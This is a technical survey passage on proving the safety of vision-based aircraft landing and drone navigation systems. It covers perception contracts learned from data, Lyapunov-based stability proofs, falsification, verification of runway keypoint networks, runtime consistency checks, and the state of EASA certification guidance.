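For comparison, *NNLander-VeriF* needed 76 seconds per cell at 16 × 16 pixels, but that time includes verifying the controller, and the hardware was older. Its runway model draws each image exactly, and the method loses precision through large cells and the bound on the motion. Estornell and colleagues already lose some precision when they bound the pixels.

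The reachable sets from Estornell and colleagues stay useful for several time steps but grow looser over time, fastest for Acrobot with the largest images. This could be because larger images are harder to bound, or because the controllers trained on them behave less predictably. Estornell and colleagues report that earlier methods could not produce such a set for even one step on Acrobot or the pole on a cart.

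The method would need an extension for landing because perspective changes the runway's shape in the image as the aircraft approaches. Rotating, shifting or enlarging a flat picture cannot reproduce this change.

### What the geometry leaves out

A geometric model covers all the positions it describes, including those nobody photographed, but it omits any effect that nobody included in it. The later papers add some of these effects, as the table shows.

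| Method | Clutter | Wrong pixels | Uncertain camera or target dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NNLander-VeriF* | No | No | No |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | If it stays out of the mask | Only as clutter | No |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | A limited amount inside the mask | Up to a fixed number | No |
| Ladner and colleagues | Only as wrong pixels | Up to a fixed number, but no missing edges | Yes |

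A limit on the number of wrong pixels applies wherever they are and whatever caused them, so it covers a small patch of glare as well as random specks. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover large obstructions or overall changes in light. When clutter enters the mask, their method may also return several candidate poses, and it then guarantees only that one of them is close to the true pose.

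Shadows can use up the allowance quickly. The boundary of a shadow across a runway appears in an edge image as a line, much like the runway's own markings, and may cross hundreds of pixels inside the mask. Worn markings have the opposite effect, because pixels that should be on are missing. A few missing pixels fit within the limit of Santa Cruz and colleagues, but Ladner and colleagues assume that noise never removes pixels along the target's edges. They allow for stripes slightly longer or shorter than expected, but not for stripes that have worn away.

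All four methods model the camera as an ideal pinhole, although real lenses bend straight lines, especially near the edge of the image. If this distortion shifts a target's 1,000-pixel outline by 3 pixels, up to 3,000 pixels will differ from the model, even without noise or clutter.

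## Landing with error bounds learned from data, and the light and weather in which they hold

A perception contract can cover light and weather without anyone writing out how they affect the image, as a geometric camera model would require. In 2023, the group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that had developed contracts for lane keeping applied them to an aircraft's final approach. Their algorithm, DaRePC ("data and requirement guided perception contracts"), looks for a contract and a range of conditions in which that contract is strong enough to prove safety.

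### The landing system

The simulated aircraft's state consists of three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. A U-Net, a neural network that labels individual pixels, finds certain key points on the runway in an image from the front camera. A classical algorithm then calculates the aircraft's position, yaw and pitch from where these points appear in the image and where they lie on the ground. The vision system does not estimate speed.

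The controller follows the 3° approach path from 2,300 m out, starting at a height of 120 m. The reference speed is 10 m/s, about a third of a light aircraft's usual approach speed. The goal is to prove that the aircraft stays inside the shrinking rectangles along this path.

Two numbers describe the environment: the intensity of the ambient light, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (−6° to 34°) relative to the runway. The nominal condition, in which the system is known to land safely from at least one starting state, has an intensity of 1.0 and an angle of 0. The researchers also analysed fog and rain but published only the results for light.

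### Refining the contract step by step

DaRePC starts with the full range of conditions and one box of starting states, then works as follows:

1. Draw random pairs of state and condition, run the vision system on each image, and fit a contract to the estimates. For each state, the contract has a centre, which predicts the estimate, and a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples.
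2. Compute the reachable set from a box of starting states, allowing any estimate in the contract at every step.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the required region throughout, the box is finished.
4. If the whole reachable set is outside the required region at some time, stop and return the box and the remaining conditions as a counterexample.
5. If only part of the set is outside, split the box in two, remove some conditions, fit a new contract and go back to step 2.

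When no boxes are left, the algorithm returns the last contract and the remaining conditions.

Splitting the box makes the reachable set more precise, and removing conditions reduces the errors the contract has to allow for. The algorithm removes the conditions in which the estimates are furthest from the true state, so it can remove a condition whose errors are large but would have been harmless.

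The researchers wanted at least 90% of the estimates to fall inside the contract. They chose the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the allowed gap between the measured and the true share, and δ is the chance of a larger gap. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, about 34,500 samples are enough if at least 91% of them are inside the contract, and the researchers used 40,000.

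Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the contract is fixed before the samples are drawn. But the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, so the 99.9% confidence doesn't strictly follow. The effect may be small with so many samples, and testing the finished contract on fresh images would remove the problem.

### Why the algorithm stops

The researchers prove that DaRePC always stops with one of its two results, under three assumptions. All estimates must conform to the contract. The contract must shrink to the vision system's actual output as the conditions narrow to the nominal one. Finally, the aircraft must either meet or violate the requirement by some margin.

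Under these assumptions, repeated splitting and removal shrink the reachable set to nearly a single flight in nominal light. That flight is either inside the required region or outside it, so the algorithm eventually gets a clear answer. Without the margin, a flight could touch the edge of the region, and the reachable set would then extend slightly beyond the edge no matter how often the algorithm refined the set.

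The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful range of conditions. If the aircraft can land safely only when the light is very close to nominal, the algorithm may return a tiny region around the nominal light.

The published algorithm also doesn't recheck boxes that it finished before the last removal. The final contract covers these boxes only if it lies inside the earlier, wider contracts. In a separate test with 80,000 samples, the contracts after zero, three and six removals were nested this way, but the test doesn't prove that they always are.

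### Dim light and glare

The first starting box is 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high. Yaw and pitch vary by less than 0.06° either way, and speed by 0.01 m/s. DaRePC found a contract from this box after 12 rounds of refinement. The contract contains 92.4% of the samples, and the reachable set computed from it stays inside the required rectangles.

The algorithm removed many of the conditions with an ambient intensity below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region at near-normal intensities, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at 14° to 23°, where glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles, the system works reliably at ambient intensities of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun makes up for the dim surroundings.

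Separate limits on intensity and sun angle therefore can't describe the safe conditions accurately. The set is also non-convex, so two conditions can be safe while one on the straight line between them is not. Glare causes this by making a patch in the middle of the range unsafe, which leaves a notch or hole with safe conditions around it. A trade-off between sun and ambient light alone would produce a slanted band, which can still be convex. The algorithm removes small parts of the range one by one, so the remaining set can have any shape.

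An operator would have to check the sun's angle and the ambient light intensity together. The angle can be calculated from the date, the time and the runway's direction, but the intensity is a simulator setting that someone would have to relate to a measurement at a real airport.

The researchers simulated 30 approaches in the accepted conditions, producing about 30,000 estimates. Of these, 98.6% were inside the contract, which leaves an average of about 14 per approach outside it, although the safety theorem requires every estimate to be inside. One of the 30 approaches left the computed reachable set, which would have been impossible if all its estimates had been inside the contract. That approach still met the requirement, but only because the required rectangles are larger than the reachable set.

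The aircraft violated the requirement in 8 of 10 simulated approaches under the rejected conditions. It met the requirement in the other two, so some flights under those conditions are safe.

The second starting box covers heights from 100 to 140 m and has 30 times the volume of the first. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample, consisting of a smaller box and a set of lighting conditions. All 30 simulated approaches from the smaller box in those conditions violated the requirement. The simulations matter because DaRePC's counterexamples, like its proofs, assume that the estimates conform to the contract.

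### A drone flying through gates

The group's second system is a quadrotor that flies through a sequence of gates in a laboratory. Its 12 state variables are its three position coordinates, its three orientation angles and their rates of change. It must stay inside a pipe-shaped region that passes through the gates.

The drone estimates its position and yaw with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses of its location. The filter moves each guess forward according to the drone's dynamics, then keeps the guesses that best match the camera image. The filter code is the same as on the real drone, but the images come from a simulator built with neural radiance fields, a technique that learns a scene from photographs and can draw it from new viewpoints. The researchers varied the fog and the ambient light.

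A contract relates each estimate to the current state, but the particle filter's error also depends on earlier images, so the same position can produce different errors depending on how the drone got there. The researchers therefore sampled along the planned path, which makes the contract less informative about a drone that has strayed from that path.

The table compares the two successful analyses.

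| | Landing | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Samples | 40,000 | At least 5,756 |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance in flights under accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Violations under accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Violations under rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

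The researchers lowered the target for the drone to 70% because its vision system is very sensitive. A contract that meets this target could have an error bound that fails for three in ten estimates. The accepted conditions form a ball-like region around clear air and full light, and the starting box is only 0.02 units wide along each position axis. The drone had 0 violations in the easy conditions and 19 in the hard ones, which is good evidence that the algorithm separates the two. It is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate in the easy conditions, since 20 successful flights are compatible with a rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

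### Lyapunov functions

A reachable set covers a particular group of starting states for a fixed time. With a Lyapunov function, one can show that a system settles near its goal without computing its path. The function assigns a number V to every state, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If V keeps falling fast enough whenever the state is outside a target set, the state must approach that set.

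Take a car whose only state is its offset x from the lane centre, and suppose that it moves towards the centre at a speed equal to the offset it sees. With a perception error v of at most 0.3 m, its rate of change is

dx/dt = −(x + v)

Let V = x²/2. Then

dV/dt = −x² − xv ≤ −|x| (|x| − 0.3)

The right-hand side is negative whenever the car is more than 0.3 m from the centre, so V falls until the car is close to that distance. A car already within 0.3 m stays there. The calculation covers every starting offset and any length of time.

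### Stability along the approach

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, combine this idea with contracts. A Lyapunov perception contract must contain the estimates the vision system produces, and outside the target set, V must decrease for every estimate the contract allows. If both requirements hold for all states and conditions, the aircraft settles towards the target set. The lane-keeping contracts are a special case, since they require the system only to preserve an invariant.

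The new landing analysis uses the same reference path. Vision now estimates only the aircraft's position, and onboard sensors measure roll, pitch and yaw directly. The Lyapunov function is

V = ½|p|² + 5[(1 − cos a) + (1 − cos b) + (1 − cos c)]

Here p is the difference in metres between the actual and the reference position, and a, b and c are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target set is all states with V ≤ 6.48. In these states the aircraft is at most 3.6 m from the reference position, since 6.48 is half of 3.6². The researchers take this tolerance from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

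The algorithm, DaReLPC, first fits a contract over all conditions, as DaRePC does. It then divides the states into small cells and uses a tool called CROWN to compute an upper bound on dV/dt in each cell. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target set, the proof succeeds. Otherwise the algorithm removes some conditions, fits a new contract and checks again. The operating conditions are those that remain when the proof succeeds. If the system is stable in nominal conditions, the algorithm will eventually find a proof, given assumptions like those for DaRePC.

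If the contract holds, an aircraft that starts in the target set stays within 3.6 m of the reference position for the whole approach. For an aircraft that starts outside the set, the proof guarantees only that V falls by at least 0.001 per second, or 0.23 over the 230 seconds it takes to fly 2,300 m at 10 m/s. If that aircraft starts 10 m from its reference position with the correct attitude, the distance bound is still 9.98 m at the end of the approach. V may fall much faster in practice, but stability alone doesn't ensure that the aircraft reaches the target set before the runway.

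The target set also barely constrains attitude. An aircraft exactly at its reference position could have a pitch error of 107° and still satisfy V ≤ 6.48. The controller should prevent this, since it receives measured angles, but a landing requirement would need a separate limit on those angles. DaRePC's shrinking rectangles are stricter in one respect, because they specify where the aircraft must be at each stage of the approach.

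### Rendered images and Google Earth

Li and colleagues applied DaReLPC to two sets of images. The first came from the simulator Gazebo, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in the 2023 analysis. The second came from Google Earth and showed Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with ambient light from 0.6 to 1 and snow level from 0 to 0.4. The algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions for both, and the researchers describe the resulting sets as non-convex.

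The Google Earth images are a harder test of the key-point detector in one way, because they show the buildings, taxiways and ground textures of real airports. But the light and snow conditions are adjustments to existing images, and the nominal condition is an unadjusted image. These tests therefore don't measure how a camera performs in falling snow or when the runway is only partly cleared.

The two results also can't be used to tell whether the vision system is more reliable on one kind of image than the other. The Gazebo analysis varies the sun's angle and includes much darker scenes, while the Google Earth analysis varies snow but not the sun's angle. Low sun, the main surprise in the Gazebo images, was therefore not tested on the Google Earth images. A direct comparison would need the same conditions on both sets.

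### Searching for failures instead

Falsification looks for a flight that violates the requirement. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues, 2021) uses the X-Plane flight simulator to land a Beechcraft Baron 58, a twin-engined light aircraft, at Ann Arbor. A neural network locates the runway in the camera image, and the software matches the image against stored pictures from the ideal approach to find the runway's corners or markings. It then calculates the aircraft's position from these points. In one version, a barometer supplies the height.

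Until the aircraft is 5 m above the ground, it must stay within five limits on its forward, sideways and vertical speed, its distance from the centreline and its height relative to the glide path. The tool Breach searches for starting states and sensor errors that would make it break one of these limits.

Shoouri and colleagues first removed the camera and added artificial noise to one state variable at a time, increasing it until Breach found a violation. Breach found none with noise of up to 6.5 m in sideways position or 2.5° in yaw. The vision system's average errors were much smaller, about 0.3 m and 0.04°. When they restored the camera and started the aircraft on the glide path, the flights met all five limits.

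However, Breach tried only five samples for each noise level. If these were random, five successes would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. A directed search may do better than random sampling, but no formula turns an unsuccessful search into a bound on the failure rate. Testing one noisy variable at a time also misses failures that require errors in several variables at once, and a camera can easily produce such errors when it misplaces the runway's corners.

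The researchers also started the aircraft off the glide path, on a grid of 441 deviations of up to 10 m sideways and vertically. With perfect measurements, the aircraft met the requirement for deviations from 6 m on one side to 7 m on the other and from 9 m below to 8 m above. With vision, these ranges shrank to 4 m on one side and 6 m on the other, and to 7 m below and 6 m above. Successes and failures were also mixed together near the boundary, so a safe result at one grid point is little evidence that the points around it are safe. The vision system usually failed when the aircraft oscillated so much that the runway left the picture.

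Such a failure is more conclusive than a successful run, because it proves that the system violates the requirement in the simulator. Engineers can replay the flight to find the cause. The violation doesn't prove that the aircraft would crash, however. Shoouri and colleagues compared their limits with data from two real flights, one by an airliner and one by a small Cessna, and both broke the limit on forward speed. They suggest that sensor noise could be responsible, and note that pilots don't have to follow the exact numbers.

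### How much evidence supports the safe conditions

Unlike falsification, DaRePC provides a proof that covers every starting state in a box, as long as the estimates conform to the contract. Conformance is still checked by sampling, as it was for lane keeping. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the contract as an "error band" of "known unknowns", a phrase it takes from Sayan Mitra, who leads the Illinois group. In the landing analysis, 7.6% of the samples fell outside that band.

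The 90% target is also an average over all accepted conditions. The patch of glare that DaRePC removed makes up about 3% of the original range of light. Another patch of that size could remain in the accepted range with every estimate in it outside the contract, and the average could still exceed 90%. The researchers plotted conformance separately for each part of the range to make such patches easier to spot.

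Each of these parts has far fewer than 40,000 samples behind it. If the range were divided into 400 equal cells, for example, each would have about 100 samples, spread over the whole approach. At the researchers' confidence level, the margin of error in a single cell would be 19 percentage points instead of 1. Achieving the original margin in every cell would require about 34,500 samples per cell, or nearly 14 million in total.

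Even then, the result would hold only for the distribution the samples came from, as the Illinois researchers acknowledge. They report that conformance rose from 92.4% on the training samples to 98.6% along simulated approaches, but it could fall at another airport. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications (2023)* instead uses contracts during flight, letting a quadcopter take another measurement before it lands if the first is too uncertain.

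The algorithm can also remove only conditions that someone has chosen to vary. If nobody varies the wear of the runway markings, the proof won't show how much wear is safe. The algorithm finds a safe part of a domain that people have already described with a few numbers, although Mitra and colleagues describe it as a way to discover operational design domains.

A domain may need to include much more, as in *LARD 2.0* (2026), a set of data and benchmarks for automated landing whose domain covers the types of airport and runway, the time of day, the weather and the geometry of the approach. At 2,300 m before the runway threshold, the aircraft may be up to 120 m to either side of the centreline and between about 82 and 237 m high, with a yaw of up to 18.5° either way. This domain is for collecting and testing images, so landing doesn't have to be possible from everywhere in it. But a vision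 system that had to work throughout it would face far more varied views than from DaRePC's first starting box, which is 10 m wide and 4 m high.

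## Verifying the runway detector alone, and what aviation certification asks for

Landing contracts set limits on the vision system's error, but their developers used sampling to check how often the network stays within them. A verifier can instead analyse the network itself and prove a limit on its output for every image in a defined set. Researchers have done this for the kind of network that finds the runway in a camera image.

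### From runway corners to a position

*LARD 2.0* describes a landing system with three stages. An object detector draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. A second network then finds keypoints in the crop, typically the runway's four corners. The last stage calculates the camera's position and orientation (its pose) from these points and needs no machine learning.

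Many keypoint networks produce a heatmap for each keypoint, a grid of numbers that are highest where the keypoint is most likely to be. The software takes the pixel with the highest value as the keypoint's position. It also has the real coordinates pₖ of each keypoint, which should appear in the image at the position vₖ given by

λₖ (vₖ, 1) = K (R pₖ + t)

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are the rotation and translation that make up the pose, and λₖ is a scaling factor. The software searches for the R and t that bring the calculated positions as close as possible to the detected ones. This is called the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. Each keypoint supplies two numbers, so four corners supply eight, two more than the pose's six unknowns.

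The effect of a pixel error depends strongly on distance. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide and cover an angle of 60°, so the focal length is about 887 pixels. A runway 45 m wide therefore appears 887 × 45 / Z pixels wide from Z metres away, and the software can estimate Z from that width. The table shows what happens if the detector places the two near corners one pixel too far apart, or moves both one pixel to the same side.

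| True distance | Width in image | Distance error, corners 1 pixel too far apart | Sideways error, both corners shifted 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 784 m | 6.8 m |
| 1,000 m | 39.9 pixels | 24 m | 1.1 m |

The distance error grows roughly with the square of the distance, while the sideways error grows only in proportion to it. This simplified example ignores the far corners and assumes that other instruments supply the camera's heading.

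### Proving that the keypoints don't move

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues took the first step toward verifying the runway detector alone, using a prototype landing system from Boeing. The system's network is a U-Net with 75 layers and about 2 million parameters. It finds 16 keypoints, namely the runway's corners and points on its threshold and touchdown markings. The software shrinks each camera image from 4,000 × 3,096 pixels to 112 × 112 and converts it to greyscale before the network processes it.

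A robustness query needs a set of permitted images, a description of the network and a limit on the output. Kouvaros and colleagues permit three kinds of change to a given image. Noise changes each pixel independently by at most ε, brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, and contrast multiplies every pixel by the same factor. The output limit is that none of the 16 keypoints may move at all, so in each heatmap the value at the keypoint's original pixel must stay above the values at the other 12,543 pixels.

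The verifier, VENUS, first bounds the value of every unit in the network. These bounds show that many of the ReLUs are always on or always off for the permitted images, so VENUS can treat them as linear. It splits the problem into cases at some of the remaining ReLUs and passes any unresolved cases to Gurobi. The researchers had to extend VENUS to handle the U-Net's branching structure. They also made it apply quick, loose bounds first, so that fewer units need the slower, more precise ones.

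They tested 20 random images, with a time limit of three hours for each query.

| Change | Size | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | ±0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | ±0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

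If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is about 0.004. The proofs succeeded only for noise about 400,000 times smaller than that, so they provide almost no evidence of robustness to real sensor noise. The brightness result is more useful, because ±0.05 is about 13 steps in either direction. The network tolerated more noise when the noise affected only a few pixels around each keypoint. With noise of 0.01, the network was robust on all the images for neighbourhoods of size 2, but on none for size 64.

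Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to cause pose errors in operation, since many of the counterexamples look identical to the original image. The brightness counterexamples support this, because a passing cloud can produce a similar change. The noise counterexamples are weaker evidence, because the verifier can set each pixel to the most harmful value allowed, a pattern that random noise would rarely match. Even a counterexample that moves a keypoint by only one pixel could matter, because one pixel in the small image covers about 36 × 28 pixels of the original.

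### Why joint limits prove more

A better output limit would allow keypoint errors that hardly affect the pose. In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) start from the largest acceptable pose error and calculate how sensitive the PnP solution is to each keypoint. From this they derive a separate limit for each keypoint. A verifier can check these limits as it would check a classifier, with each pixel as a class.

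Separate limits must allow for the worst combination of errors. In the runway example, suppose the landing system tolerates a one-pixel error in the runway's width. Each near corner may then move by only half a pixel, in case the two move apart. This rules out moving both corners two pixels to the left, even though that leaves the width unchanged. A joint limit can instead restrict the difference between the two errors.

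Luo and Liu (2026) verify all the keypoints together in *From Decoupled to Coupled*. They illustrate the advantage with two keypoints in a 3 × 3 image, where the sum of the four coordinate errors must lie between −1 and 1. Of the 81 combinations of positions, 30 meet this condition, but the separate limits in their example allow only three.

Their method first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network can produce for the permitted images. It then searches this set for heatmaps whose highest pixels violate the joint limit. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the program has no solution, the network is robust for all the permitted images. Finding a solution is inconclusive, because the set is an over-approximation and may include heatmaps the network cannot produce.

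Luo and Liu tested the method on images of an aeroplane parked at an airport, not on runways. The network has about 657,000 parameters and finds 23 keypoints on the aeroplane in images of 64 × 64 pixels. The permitted images are all blends of an original with up to four altered versions. In some tests, each altered version has a person, vehicle or similar object pasted in, beside the aeroplane or overlapping it. In others, the brightness or contrast of the whole image changes.

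At full tolerance, the pose may be off by up to 10° about each axis and by up to 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes. The table shows the share of images verified and, for the joint method, the average time per image at full tolerance.

| Permitted change | Separate, full tolerance | Joint, full | Joint, half | Joint, one fifth | Joint, one tenth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered image, object beside aeroplane | 47.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 71.6% | 10.3% | 12 s |
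| Four altered images, objects beside aeroplane | 53.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 62.1% | 7.2% | 36 s |
| One altered image, object overlapping | 50.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 64.2% | 6.2% | 40 s |
| Four altered images, objects overlapping | 31.0% | 51.6% | 46.8% | 20.9% | 1.9% | 231 s |
| Brightness ±2 (of 255) | 54.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 63.7% | 7.2% | 66 s |
| Contrast ±1% | 54.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 64.7% | 8.2% | 48 s |

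With separate limits, the verifier proved nothing at half the tolerance or below. In the hardest case at full tolerance, it took 66 seconds instead of 231. The joint method is practical only because it discards pixels that cannot be the highest in their heatmap. For objects beside the aeroplane, this cuts the yes-or-no variables from about 94,000 to about 50. Objects that overlap the aeroplane make the heatmaps less predictable, so hundreds or thousands of variables remain.

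When Luo and Liu drew 100 random blends for each image, between 68% and 91% of the images in the six tests at one tenth of the tolerance passed every time. Most of the difference between these shares and the verified ones could come from loose bounds, though random blends can also miss failures. The low verified rates therefore don't show that the network is fragile. The percentages exclude images on which the network exceeds the limit without any change. At one tenth of the tolerance, only 97 of the 200 original images qualified, so the 10 successful proofs in the table's first row cover 5% of all the images.

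### One image at a time

These proofs cover the keypoints, but the pose limits depend on a linear approximation of PnP. A large or unusual keypoint error could therefore affect the pose more than the approximation predicts.

The set of permitted images is also narrow. The proof doesn't cover a person who walks across the scene, because blending two images with the person in different places produces two faint figures, not one person halfway between them. Similarly, blending an image of an empty apron with one of a person on it produces a half-transparent person. Blending brighter and darker images does represent a uniform change in light well, but a change of ±2 out of 255 is under 1% of the range.

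Unlike Kouvaros and colleagues, Luo and Liu compare the network's output with the true keypoints, so they also prove that the estimate is accurate, but only near labelled images. At 70 m/s, an aircraft takes about 82 seconds to fly from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway. At 30 images a second, its camera takes about 2,450 images in that time, few if any of which will lie within a verified neighbourhood. A proof about the flight would have to cover every position and connect the keypoint errors to the controller, as the closed-loop landing proofs attempt to do.

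### A consistency check from satellite navigation

Even if nobody can verify the network for every image, the aircraft can still check each estimate during the approach. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a landing system that does this. Its network estimates the positions of the runway's four corners and a standard deviation for each coordinate.

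The network converts a heatmap into weights that add up to one and uses them to average the pixel positions, instead of taking the pixel with the highest value. This operation, called soft argmax, can locate a corner to a fraction of a pixel. The researchers trained three standard networks with it on 10,093 runway images and tested them on 1,261 others. The average errors were 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pixels, compared with 10.59, 2.50 and 1.46 for the same networks with a conventional output layer. All the models processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

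The standard deviations are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that errors fall within the predicted ranges as often as predicted. The training loss penalises standard deviations that are too small or too large for the actual errors. In the tests, the predictions were slightly overconfident, so the researchers suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

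However, a network can give a badly wrong output with high confidence when an image is unlike its training data. The researchers therefore adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With more, it can check whether the signals are consistent.

The landing system calculates the pose that best fits the four corners, then works out where the corners should appear from that pose. It divides each difference from the detected position by the predicted standard deviation, and adds up the squares to get a statistic S. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold s is

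P(S > s) = exp(−s/2)

A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 images, or one every 33 seconds on average at 30 images a second. Calibration matters a lot here. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the rate rises to about 8 in 1,000, or one every 4 seconds. (As printed, the algorithm uses the density of the chi-squared distribution instead of the cumulative probability and would reject the most consistent images, but the accompanying text describes the test correctly.)

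In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The researchers imitated this fault by shifting the far corners by 184 m in all the test images. The resulting values of S were clearly separate from the values for the unaltered predictions, which closely followed the theoretical distribution. The researchers report no detection rate, and the result depends on the camera. With the 1,024-pixel camera from the earlier example, moving the far end of a 3 km runway by 184 m shifts it by less than one pixel in an image taken 1,000 m before the threshold. The original images in this test were about three times as wide as that camera's.

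The check can also miss large errors. The eight corner coordinates can be wrong in eight independent ways, and to a first approximation six of these look exactly like a change of pose. If the network predicts a runway that is slightly too large, the corners still fit together perfectly, but the calculated position is too close. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors. It would also miss a detection of the wrong runway if two parallel runways were identical. More keypoints would help, since the 16 in Boeing's system provide 26 coordinates beyond the six needed to determine pose, while four corners provide only two.

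### Inspecting the network's internal features

Another way to check an estimate is to examine how the network arrived at it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. This one uses 256 patches with 384 numbers each.

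The researchers used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 patterns, or atoms, such that a combination of at most eight of them approximates the numbers for any patch. They compared how often each atom was active in images from one flight simulator and three kinds of satellite imagery. They labelled the half with the most even activity across these four sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". In the examples they show, contentful atoms respond to runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon, while stylistic ones respond to textures and other features of a particular source.

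By their measure, 82% of the output layer's reliance falls on contentful atoms, which suggests that the network mostly uses features of the runway. But the measure counts how often an atom is active, and an atom that appears in only one source tends to be active less often. Some of the 82% may therefore reflect frequency. The share also doesn't predict accuracy. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first.

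Even the first network's error is close to the level at which position estimates become poor. According to Valentin and colleagues, errors of more than two pixels can put the position estimate off by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path. The network's mean error on the test images was 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, because its errors were much larger on some images than on most.

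They also built a monitor that checks whether the atoms the network needs are active. It uses 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those are contentful. Given one image with a runway and one without, the monitor gives the first a higher score 96% of the time. This is an easy test, since all four corners lie outside the frame in every negative example. The test shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not that it can detect an estimate five pixels off. The researchers also warn that if all four sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method would wrongly label it as contentful.

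### What certification asks for

Neither monitoring nor a robustness proof is enough to certify a landing system. For large transport aircraft, the target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such a failure. That is about 37 years of the world's commercial air traffic, assuming roughly 40 million flights a year that last two hours each.

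Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, testing alone is not enough for verification because, as Valentin and colleagues summarise it, tests cannot show that there are no errors. Developers normally also trace the software back to its requirements and review how it works. This is difficult for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data, and no engineer has specified what each weight should do.

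EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* addresses this problem for systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work together with one (Level 2), so it doesn't cover a landing system that operates without a pilot. EASA asks developers to manage the training process and data as part of the safety case, and to monitor the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation. The consistency check described above monitors the output, and the atom monitor is an attempt to monitor the internal representation.

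Formal methods have a limited role in this approach. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists the requirements of the European guidance, including verification against a formal specification and evidence that the model is stable and robust throughout its ODD. A robustness proof can supply some of the evidence on stability. The requirement for a formal specification is harder to meet because none exists at the pixel level. A limit on keypoint or position error can substitute for one, but checking it still requires images with known positions or a model of the camera.

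The same paper describes the limits of formal methods for a much simpler kind of network. The verifier Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose inputs are a few numbers instead of images. But the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size. The paper concludes that formal verification can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used it to show that a network agrees with a reference policy over its entire input space.

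### Rules still being written

EASA published the current version of its guidance, Issue 02, in March 2024. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places Issue 03 in a phase of work from 2024 to 2027. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described the guidance from EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration as initial.

Binding European rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, a draft for public comment, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA states that the draft responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework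 to particular areas of aviation.

The industry standard for developing these systems has two names, ARP6983 at the US-based SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart, EUROCAE. A joint committee of the two organizations has worked on machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave a target of 31 December 2026.

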